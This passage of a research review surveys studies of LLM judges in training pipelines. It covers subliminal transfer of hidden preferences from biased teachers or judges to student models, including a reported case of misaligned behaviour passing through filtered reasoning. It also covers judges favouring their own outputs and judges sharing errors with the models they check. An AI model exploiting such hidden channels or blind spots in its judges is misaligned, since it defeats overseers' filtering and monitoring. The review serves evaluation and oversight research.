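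The new lists mattered more than the extra training. At higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes over 25,800. Feng, Springer and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small dataset, while a large one makes it favour a simpler solution that includes the preference. They chose the learning rate that gave the strongest preference in each case, so their figures may overstate the effect of an ordinary training run.

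Penalties that keep a student close to its starting weights also strengthened the effect. By contrast, *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* reports that penalizing changes in the model's output probabilities, most strongly early in training, substantially reduced the effect. The two kinds of penalty restrict different things, so both results may hold, but neither supports a general rule that gentler training is safer.

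Nief and colleagues had stronger evidence that the effect is fragile. They trained their cat-preferring student model with Qwen's standard system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. When they tested it with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT, the share of answers naming the cat fell from 39% to 1%. A test run in one setting can therefore miss a trait that appears in another.

### When the student sees only scores

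In all these experiments, the student trains on text from the biased model. A judge normally contributes only a choice or a score, which might seem too little to pass on an unrelated preference.

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge can pass on a preference through its choices between a student's answers. An unbiased student wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. The judge, another copy of the same model, compared how probable each list was with and without an instruction to love a particular animal. The list with the largest difference became the preferred answer for training, and the list with the smallest became the rejected one. Training moved the student's preference towards the judge's animal, and reversing the labels moved it away. The effect varied across animals and was weakest for pandas. The procedure also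 isolated the instruction's influence by subtracting each list's score without the instruction, which an ordinary judge would not do.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, published in October, Kim and Choi (2026) removed this subtraction. Their students, two models with one to two billion parameters, wrote lists of invented words or decimal numbers. The judge was usually the student's base model, given a preference for one animal through an instruction or fine-tuning. It gave higher scores to lists to which it assigned higher probability. The student wrote eight lists for each prompt, and training made it more likely to write those that scored above the group's average.

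Any such training changes a student in ways unrelated to animals, so Kim and Choi trained students in pairs. The two students in a pair started from the same weights and prompts, but one student's judge preferred, say, sloths and the other's preferred lemurs. Kim and Choi measured transfer by how far the students' preferences moved apart in the direction of their judges' preferences.

Kim and Choi combined two students, two ways of creating the preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals into 48 design cells. They excluded two cells because the students wrote too few valid lists. They established transfer in 17 of the remaining 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, which aims to limit false positives to about one in twenty reported findings. In six of the 17, the students had written only numbers. The cells are not fully independent, and only ten passed a stricter correction that allows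 for this, even with the rate loosened to 10%.

To explain why the other cells failed, Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages. In the first, emission, the judge's preference has to affect its scores, which it did in 45 of the 46 usable cells. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and an animal's name in the instruction also made them favour larger or smaller numbers. This often happened even when the instruction said to hate the animal, so what Kim and Choi call a trait is partly a side effect of mentioning the animal's name.

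The second stage, absorption, requires the judge to favour lists that happen to push this particular student towards the animal. The third, transfer, requires those small pushes to add up over the 80 training steps instead of cancelling out. The fourth, behaviour, requires the shift in the student's internal probabilities to change its answers. A judge's preference can therefore show clearly in its scores without influencing the student.

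Kim and Choi checked the cause in two cells by giving both students the average of the two judges' scores. The students changed as much overall as before, but the transfer disappeared. The difference between the judges accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in scores, so someone examining the scores as a whole could easily miss it.

The effects were small, typically changing the relative odds of the two animal names by about 7% between the paired students. If one student was evenly split between sloths and lemurs, the other would favour sloths by about 51.7% to 48.3%. Kim and Choi sampled actual answers in twelve cells and saw the choice of animal shift in two, but neither shift was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

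Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any cell when the judge came from the other model family. Larger judges, with eight billion parameters, also produced none, even when they belonged to the student's family. These judges' preferences still affected their scores, but the lists they favoured didn't push the student towards the animal. Each cell had only eight pairs of students, compared with up to 28 in the main experiment, so the comparisons could have missed a small effect. But when Kim and Choi pooled the cells, the effect was clearly weaker with judges from the other family. Changing the judge's family may block this route, but it would not remove a preference for flattery that both families share.

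### From animals to ordinary biases

Animal preferences are easy to measure and have nothing to do with number lists, so they are good for showing that the effect exists. They are also simple, and most experimenters created them by instructing a model to think about the animal all the time. Cloud and colleagues reported that misaligned behaviour passed through filtered mathematical reasoning, but it is still unknown how well more complex behaviours transfer in general.

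Kim and Choi also tested preferences about the manner of an answer, which are closer to ordinary biases. They instructed judges to love rude, harsh or persuasive answers and again had the students write only invented words or numbers. By the end of training, six of twelve experimental conditions showed transfer, but in two of those the student moved away from the judge's preference. The choices implied by the students' probabilities shifted by at most one percentage point. An ordinary reward model could have a similar incidental preference, perhaps inherited from its base model, but these results don't suggest that the preference would reliably pass to the student or affect its answers much.

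Flattery and outdated harvest figures are visible in the text, so they don't need a hidden way to pass into the training data. The closest everyday parallel to subliminal learning is a bias in proportions. Suppose a generator writes 100 biographies of nurses and makes 95 of them women. Each biography may be accurate and well written, so a judge that reads them one at a time has no reason to reject any. Anyone who thought to count the men and women across the whole set would find the imbalance.

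## Measurements of AI judges' preference for their own outputs

A judge that favors one generator's writing can skew a dataset toward it, even if every answer the judge keeps is good. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of related models, above equally good outputs from other models. A strong model should choose its own answers over a weak model's most of the time, so doing so does not by itself show self-preference.

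Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, put this distinction into the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(judge picks its own answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(δ + b)).

Here δ is how much better the judge's own answer truly is than the other one, and b is the judge's bias towards its own answer. The judge picks its own answer about 60% of the time when δ = 0.4 and b = 0, and also when δ = 0 and b = 0.4. Measuring self-preference from the judge's choices therefore requires a separate estimate of quality, and the studies differ mainly in where they get that estimate.

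### Recognising a text and favouring it

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote them. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of pairs and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers averaged each judge's confidence over both orders.

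They had no quality labels for the summaries, but they had an indirect sign of bias. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a score of 60% against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 55% on the same pairs. The scores add up to more than 100%, so at least one judge is overrating itself. The models' actual scores also added up to more than 100%. That may only mean that each model has its own preferences and writes to suit them, but a filter would still be biased.

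The study is best known for linking this preference to *self-recognition*, a model's ability to tell its own outputs from other texts. GPT-4 picked out its own summary with 73.5% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could do so only when the other summary was by a person. Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on the recognition task, and 500 articles were enough to raise accuracy above 90%. Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference increased roughly linearly with self-recognition.

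The researchers tested two other explanations. First, fine-tuning might have made the models write better summaries, which would justify the preference, but judges on average slightly preferred the original models' summaries. Second, any fine-tuning might change how the models judge. To check this, they trained further copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, and these copies fell on the same line.

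Panickssery and colleagues say that their experiments support a causal link without fully validating it, which seems right. The recognition and quality questions both showed two summaries and required the answer "1" or "2", so a habit of choosing its own summary, learned in recognition training, could have carried over to the model's quality judgements. Results for individual pairs were also mixed. After training, the link between recognising a particular summary and preferring it became stronger in GPT-3.5, but in Llama 2 it became stronger on one set of articles and weaker on the other. The experiment shows that training a model to recognise its own text can increase self-preference, but not that recognition explains self-preference in judges without that training.

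### Subtracting a panel's verdict

Chen, Wang and colleagues estimated answer quality with a panel of three other models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their *DBG score* is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer, minus the share in which the panel picks the judge's answer.

Subtracting the panel's preference rate can change the conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in 52.3% of comparisons, while the panel preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated itself by the panel's standard. Comparing Qwen only with Llama, which preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of comparisons, would suggest mild self-preference by Qwen.

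Small models had the highest scores. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger judges are less biased, but much of this difference may be due to competence. The opponent was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. If the panel gave the smallest Qwen model's answers 8% of the wins, a judge that chose at random would give them 50% and score 42 points without favouring either model.

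Scores also depend on how evenly matched the two models are. By the formula, a bias of 0.4 adds about 10 points when the answers are equally good, but under 4 points when the judge's answer has a lead of 2. Small scores are hard to interpret because the panel makes mistakes too. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the panel agreed with them 74 times, and it gave one model an overall win rate three points higher than people did.

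Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, dealt with guessing more directly. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 questions and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score each answer out of 10. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. They measured how often a judge picked its own answer in such pairs, then subtracted a baseline measured on pairs without its answers, which removes a general preference for a style or position. They also dropped any judge that picked the better answer in less than 80% of pairs with a large quality gap.

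Among the judges that passed, more capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased. However, the pairs were only roughly equal. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, about twice the margin that counted as a tie.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Researchers can check answers to mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks directly, instead of relying on the panel. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models. They measured the judges' accuracy only on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. Self-preference is *legitimate* when the judge picks its own correct answer and *harmful* when it picks its own wrong answer.

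Strong judges were usually right when they preferred their own answers. The largest Qwen and Llama judges were right more than 95% of the time when they chose their own answers to competition mathematics problems, and 81–89% of the time on factual questions and programming tasks. Models that solved more problems were also generally more accurate judges.

Strong judges are less reliable on the problems they get wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other was correct, it still preferred its own in 86% of mathematics pairs and 73% of factual ones. These figures are compatible with the others. Suppose a judge's answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 pairs, and it picks its own answer in all of those and in four of the other five. Its self-preference is then legitimate in 95 of 99 cases, or 96%, but it has accepted 80% of its own mistakes, so a developer who used it as a filter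 would keep most of the errors the filter was meant to remove.

But a judge that can't solve a problem may pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it, so picking its own isn't necessarily self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) controls for this by taking pairs in which the judge's own answer was the worse one and replacing that answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge picks its own wrong answer 54% of the time and the other model's wrong answer 34% of the time, only the 20-point difference counts as self-preference.

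They reran the experiments of four earlier studies with this control, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and both Chen groups. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference first measured exceeded the control. The results for individual judges varied widely:

| Judge and task | Chance of picking its own worse answer | Excess over control, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, competition mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 |
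| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, competition mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat instructions | 39.1% | 6.8 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

The 10.4% is an average over experiments, and in roughly 40% of them the excess was zero or negative. Some judges have none of the bias that earlier studies reported, while a few large models have a third or more of it. The first row is based on only 20 problems, but the larger Qwen judges showed an excess on several tasks.

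The last row is surprising because it repeats the setting of the 2024 study. GPT-4 was less likely to pick the worse summary when GPT-4 had written it than when another model had. GPT-5 judged which summaries were worse, so its own preferences may have influenced this result.

Roytburg and colleagues matched the answers only by whether they lost to the same rival, so one wrong answer could still be more persuasive than the other. The overall finding held when they repeated the analysis using only other models' answers that made the same mistake as the judge's. A more important limitation for training data is that if some of the replacement answers came from the judge's own model family, the control would also have subtracted any preference the judge has for that family's answers.

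The control also weakens the evidence for a proposed remedy, which is to have judges reason at length before the verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges accepted fewer of their own wrong answers when they did this. With the control in place, reasoning had inconsistent effects, and several Qwen judges became more self-preferring. Reasoning may help a judge spot mistakes in general without removing its preference for its own answers.

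### The effect of an authorship label

If recognition causes self-preference, telling a judge that it wrote a text should also make it favor that text. Panickssery and colleagues tested this by labelling the summaries, sometimes falsely. On one set of news articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary was labelled as theirs. Neither showed a clear effect on the other set, and Llama 2 showed none on either.

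Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the effect of the label from the effect of the writing. They gave ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients. Each model repeatedly chose the 20 it judged most useful for a story. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. No selection contained any of the judge's own prose, but the choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made them about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

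Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most other judges also rated its selections highly. Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and leaving out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. The judges had no prose to score, so this doesn't rule out a bias towards familiar prose.

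They then chose pairs of selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one made by the judge and one by another model. They showed the judge each selection twice, labeled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

| Actual source | Average score with own label | Average score with other label |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

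The label changed scores by about 0.4 points, while the true author made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to outputs labelled as their own. Compared with the unlabelled scores, the average was higher under the judges' own label and lower under the other label.

Data pipelines rarely label answers with their author, and those labels are easy to remove. The risk is greater in a self-rewarding loop if the prompt identifies the answer as the model's own. If every candidate gained 0.4 points, best-of-N selection would still pick the same winner, but more answers would pass a fixed score threshold, including more bad ones.

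### Preference leakage

Developers often train a student on one model's outputs and then evaluate the student with the same model or a relative. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied whether the judge then favours the student. They distinguish three ways in which the generator and the judge can be related:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers fine-tuned it from the other model or trained it on the other's outputs.
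- They belong to the same family, such as different versions or sizes of GPT.

Their main experiment tested the closest relationship. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. They used versions of Mistral and Qwen that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, to avoid traces of other models' outputs. The three original models then judged the resulting students against one another on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

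The *preference leakage score* measures how much two judges, on average, favor the students trained on their own data. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins over Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than that in relative terms. The score is the average of this excess and the corresponding excess for Gemini and its student. For evenly matched students, a score of 20% means that each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins.

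| Generators and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The measured preference for the judges' own students is large in every comparison that involves Gemini and close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. If each of the three judges favoured its own student, all three rows should show it. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, or Gemini may account for most of the effect. The score can't distinguish these explanations because it only measures how far two judges disagree in favour of their own students. Apart from ties, one student's win is the other's loss, so the score doesn't identify which judge is biased.

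Li and colleagues also report that the score rises with the share of the generator's text in the training data and with how closely the generator and judge are related. Judges favoured smaller students more than larger ones, perhaps because smaller students mostly pick up surface features such as formatting. The judges had trouble recognising their own students' writing, so they probably don't need to recognise it to favour it.

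### Studies that found no family favour

Two studies from autumn 2026 looked for the same bias in newer models and did not find it. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to coach dental hygiene students. Five judges scored the models' answers on seven measures. Two judges came from the same model families as the trained models, and the researchers compared them with Gemma-4-31B, which belongs to neither family.

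In 14 comparisons with Gemma, neither judge clearly favoured the student from its own family. The only clear difference was on correctness, where the Qwen judge scored the Granite student slightly above the Qwen student, while Gemma scored it slightly below. But the comparison used only 200 answers per student, and many scores were near the maximum, so a small bias could have gone unnoticed.

The same study tested for preference leakage. Claude Sonnet 5 had written all the training examples, and the judges included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers expected a biased Claude judge to become more generous, relative to the GPT judge, as the students trained on more of Claude's examples. No measure showed this pattern in both students. However, even the smallest training set had about a thousand examples. If those were enough to give the students Claude's style, the Claude judge's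 bias could already have been at full strength, and this test would have missed it.

Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, tested how well models judge transcripts of customer-service agents. Three of the judges had also generated some of the transcripts. One was 9.1 points more accurate on its own transcripts than on other models', one was 0.6 points less accurate, and one was 15.7 points less accurate. These differences largely followed how difficult each model's transcripts were for all 25 judges. Chang and colleagues conclude that self-preference was not systematic.

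Both transcripts in a pair came from the same model, so no judge had to choose between its own output and another model's. The study is therefore weak evidence about self-preference as the other studies define it. It is more relevant to a developer whose candidate outputs all come from one generator, because it suggests that a judge related to that generator isn't necessarily worse at ranking them.

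### Familiar text and human training data

A model may prefer its own text without recognizing that it wrote it. Models predict their own text well, and earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues linked self-preference to a preference for predictable text. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts a text, with 1 as the lowest possible value. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) reports typical perplexities for Llama-3.1-8B of 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on answers by other small models and 7.04 on answers by people.

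They fine-tuned this model and its 70-billion-parameter version on answers written by people, by several models, or by Llama models alone, using the same prompts each time. All three datasets reduced self-preference, with human answers reducing it most and Llama-only answers least. This fits the familiarity explanation, since training on human answers also made the models' own writing less predictable to the original Llama. But it doesn't prove that familiarity was the cause, because the datasets differed in other ways too. For example, the human answers were on average about a third as long as the models' answers.

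Schaffelder and Gatt's result implies that training on one model's text in a retraining loop doesn't necessarily increase self-preference. But a developer who replaces human text with model text loses some of the reduction in self-preference that the human text would have brought.

### What the bias does to a dataset

Suppose two equally good generators each answer every prompt, and a judge related to one of them chooses which answer to keep. If the judge picks the related model's answer in 60% of pairs, 60% of the kept data come from that model. Checking the quality of individual answers would not reveal the imbalance, because the rejected answers were just as good.

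The effect of self-preference on the dataset depends on how the generators differ. Suppose the judge's relative flatters the user in 30% of its answers, the other generator does so in 10%, and the judge is indifferent to flattery. Choosing between them at random would make 20% of the dataset flattering. The biased judge, which picks its relative 60% of the time, raises this to 22%, and a judge that picked its relative 90% of the time would raise it to 28%. Self-preference alone can't push the share above the relative's 30%, but a judge that rewards flattery directly can.

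Self-preference does more harm when the relative's answer is wrong and the other one is right. With the excess that Roytburg and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-72B on competition mathematics, 100 such pairs would put about 54 wrong answers into the dataset. Removing self-preference would prevent about 20 of these errors and leave about 34.

In many pipelines, all the candidates come from a single generator, so a self-preference bonus that is equal for all of them doesn't change their ranking. Self-preference can still matter if the judge favours text that is familiar to it, because some of the generator's answers will be more typical of it than others. The judge would then favour the most typical answers and narrow the data towards the generator's existing tendencies, much like the sharpening that Huang and colleagues studied.

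None of these measurements shows what happens to a student trained on the selected data. The student learns only from the text, so a 60% share for one generator changes the student only where the two generators write differently. Li and colleagues did train students, but on everything the generator wrote, and they used the judge only afterwards. Their result shows that a student can pick up features that a related judge favors, but not that such a judge's selections make a student more biased or less accurate. Testing that would require a control student trained on random picks from the same pairs.

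## Measurements of errors and values that judges share with generators

A judge that ignores who wrote an answer can still pass the generator's mistakes, because it may have the same false beliefs. In the earlier example, only shared errors survived every round of selection, so how well a filter can work is limited by how much its judge's errors differ from the generator's.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term *false agreement* for cases where two models accept the same false claim. Suppose the first model accepts a share p₁ of all false claims and the second a share p₂. The rate of false agreement is then

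p₁ · p₂ + ρ · √(p₁ · (1 − p₁)) · √(p₂ · (1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance. The second is the extra overlap that comes from correlation.

Suppose the generator accepts 10% of false claims and the judge accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%. The overlap is largest, at 5%, when the generator makes every mistake the judge makes. So out of 100 false claims that the generator accepts, the judge would accept about 5, 25 or 50 in these three cases. The judge's accuracy is the same in all three, so a developer can't tell from an accuracy score how well the judge will filter a particular generator's errors.

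### Wrong answers that models have in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. It used existing results for 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and for 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. It counted only the questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

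Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that both answer wrongly would agree a third of the time if they picked at random. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, random picking would give 12.7% agreement, and the actual rate was 42.3%. Some agreement above chance is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But a judge that chooses the same wrong option as the generator will pass the error, whatever made that option tempting.

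On the Hugging Face questions, Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to how often two models agreed on their errors, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, while two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Choosing a judge from another company therefore gives limited protection against shared errors, especially among the best models. One HELM pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced a link between the models.

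Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar rise with accuracy using a different measure. Their measure, CAPA, compares the agreement between two models with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 25% of the questions and both would pick the same wrong option on 8.3%, so they would agree on 33.3%. If they actually agree on 60%, κ is 0.4. A κ of 0 would mean they agree only as often as independent models would. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

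Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, but faulty answer keys may explain some of it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists errors in the answer key of MMLU-Pro, one of the two tests behind the result. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error, and such questions make up a larger share of apparent errors as models improve.

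Newer models still fail on the same questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that a group of 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one test and 6 of 200 in a harder one. Both rates are about 3%, far more than the average correlation between pairs would predict, and the excess remained when the group had only one model per developer. Some of these questions may also have faulty answer keys, but where the errors are real, no judge from the group would have caught them.

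Agreement is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested how well agreement among a model's own samples predicts correctness and found rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model. Models from different providers also shared confident errors more often than chance would explain.

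### What shared errors do to a judge's verdicts

Kim and colleagues also used one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for marking all the other models. This judge credited wrong answers that matched its own and marked down correct answers to questions it had got wrong. It therefore overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones. Favouritism can't explain this, because the marking consisted only of comparing answers. A filter of this kind would also throw away correct answers to questions the judge gets wrong, which are some of the most useful training data.

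Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose multiple-choice answers resembled their own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy.

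Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", a name that suggests a broader form of self-preference. But a judge that didn't favor similar models could produce the same pattern, because it would grade wrong answers as correct when they matched its own errors. Their data can't distinguish the two explanations, and they note that they have not shown that similarity causes the pattern.

They also trained student models on labels from weaker models, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. Students improved more when they and the labelling model made different mistakes. After adjusting for the difference in accuracy, the correlation between similarity of mistakes and improvement was modest, at −0.35, but it suggests that a student has less to learn from a model that shares its errors.

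### A check that needs no answer key

Calculating false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, and developers rarely know this about the text they want to filter. Gorbett and colleagues devised a partial check that works without an answer key. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Each model judges the two claims separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if two models each accept both claims, they must have made the same error.

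Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so the check proves that false agreement is at least 6%. In the other 4, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a *flip*. When two models flip the same pair, their verdicts are as consistent as those of two models that are right, so no analysis of the verdicts alone can reveal these errors.

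This is a serious gap for filtering, because a model that firmly holds a mistake still flips its verdict and so passes the check. For example, a model that has learned the outdated rice harvest will accept the old figure and reject the new one. The check mostly catches models that are unsure or that tend to say yes to everything.

Gorbett and colleagues ran the check on open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check proved 30–78% of the false agreement between models' answers, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of what two models both accepted was false, but the check could prove only 2–11% false without labels.

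### Pairing models from different families

In the same study, Gorbett and colleagues tested whether a second model from another family makes a better check. They used five datasets and 15 open models from five families, for a total of 498 combinations of two models and a dataset. For this comparison, they used probes instead of the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

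The correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families. False agreement barely differed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of probe, the correlation was again higher within families than across them (0.42 against 0.35), but false agreement was slightly lower (8.4% against 8.9%).

The formula shows how this can happen. The rates below are invented, apart from the correlations of 0.36 and 0.26:

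| False claims the generator accepts | False claims the judge accepts | Correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |
| 15% | 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

Switching to a judge with less correlated errors helps a little, but most of the gain disappears if the new judge is slightly less accurate. Making both models more accurate helps more, even if their errors stay just as correlated.

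In the study, two of the five families had only one model each, so those two models appeared only in cross-family pairs. They were also less accurate than average. With them excluded, false agreement was the same within and across families for one type of probe and about one point lower across families for the other.

Individual combinations varied much more, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more from testing a particular generator and judge on labelled examples than from checking whether the two belong to the same family.

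Both models in each pair judged fixed claims from existing datasets, and neither read text the other had written. Gorbett and colleagues expect errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's text, but they did not test this.

### Judges that read generated answers

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models judge one another's solutions on nine benchmarks. They measured a judge's benefit as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all the generator's answers. If a generator is right 60% of the time and 75% of the accepted answers are right, the benefit is 15 percentage points.

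Models gained least when they judged their own solutions and most when a model from another family judged them. The more a judge's own solutions resembled the generator's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Training models to reason made them better judges of other families' solutions but reduced what they gained from judging their own.

These results favour changing model families more than those of Gorbett and colleagues do. The difference in tasks may explain this, because a judge that reads a solution can find familiar but faulty reasoning convincing, which can't happen when it judges a bare claim.

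The gain also varied by subject, and was largest for mathematics and logic puzzles and smallest for questions that require factual knowledge. A completed Sudoku grid is easy to check, even for someone who couldn't have solved the puzzle. Checking a harvest figure takes the same knowledge as supplying it, so the judge is likely to fail on the same facts that the generator gets wrong.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case with questions about medical images. Six models with roughly four to eight billion parameters each checked their own answers and accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high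 when the judge had produced it. At those odds, a judge that accepted 70% of other models' errors would accept between 84% and 95% of its own.

Self-preference could explain that difference, but another test suggests shared error. When a model answered the question again without seeing the first answer, it made the same or a compatible mistake in 79% of the cases where the first answer was known to be wrong. Hiding the first answer prevents the model from simply agreeing with it, but the model still misreads the image. The percentage may be quite different for larger models or text-only questions.

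### Rubric judges with a different design

A judge that works differently from the generator might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with rubric judges, which score an output against a list of criteria. Two of the judges, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are decision models, which give a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. The other three were ordinary language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which reason before they answer. All five judged the same 5,003 pairs of an output and a criterion, which humans had also labeled. The outputs included essays, dialogues and chatbot replies.

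Rao and Callison-Burch selected Jev's 84 most confident errors on criteria with graded levels, such as a score from 1 to 5. The three language models gave the same wrong verdict as Jev in 242 of 252 cases (96%). If their errors were independent of Jev's, they would have matched in about 50% of cases, based on how often each model gave that verdict to other outputs with the same criterion and human label. For the Decider's most confident errors, the models matched in 86.5% of cases, compared with 48% expected from independent errors.

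"Error" here means a judgment that differs from the human label, which is not always a mistake. Human raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors on outputs that several people had rated. The raters may also have followed conventions that were missing from the criteria given to the models. On a set of essays by English learners, people gave one of the top two levels in 36% of cases, while Jev and the three language models did so in at most 4%.

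The judges departed from human labels in very similar ways, and on all seven sets of graded criteria they agreed with one another more than with people. A developer who replaced one of these language models with Jev would save a lot of money but would probably keep much the same faults in the data. Shared training material is one possible reason, since the code that produced the Decider's training data uses an OpenAI model to label examples, but the study can't establish the cause.

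### Values that reward models inherit

Judges can also share values with a generator. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They had each model score a long list of one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and then ranked the words by score. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the worst thing instead of the greatest.

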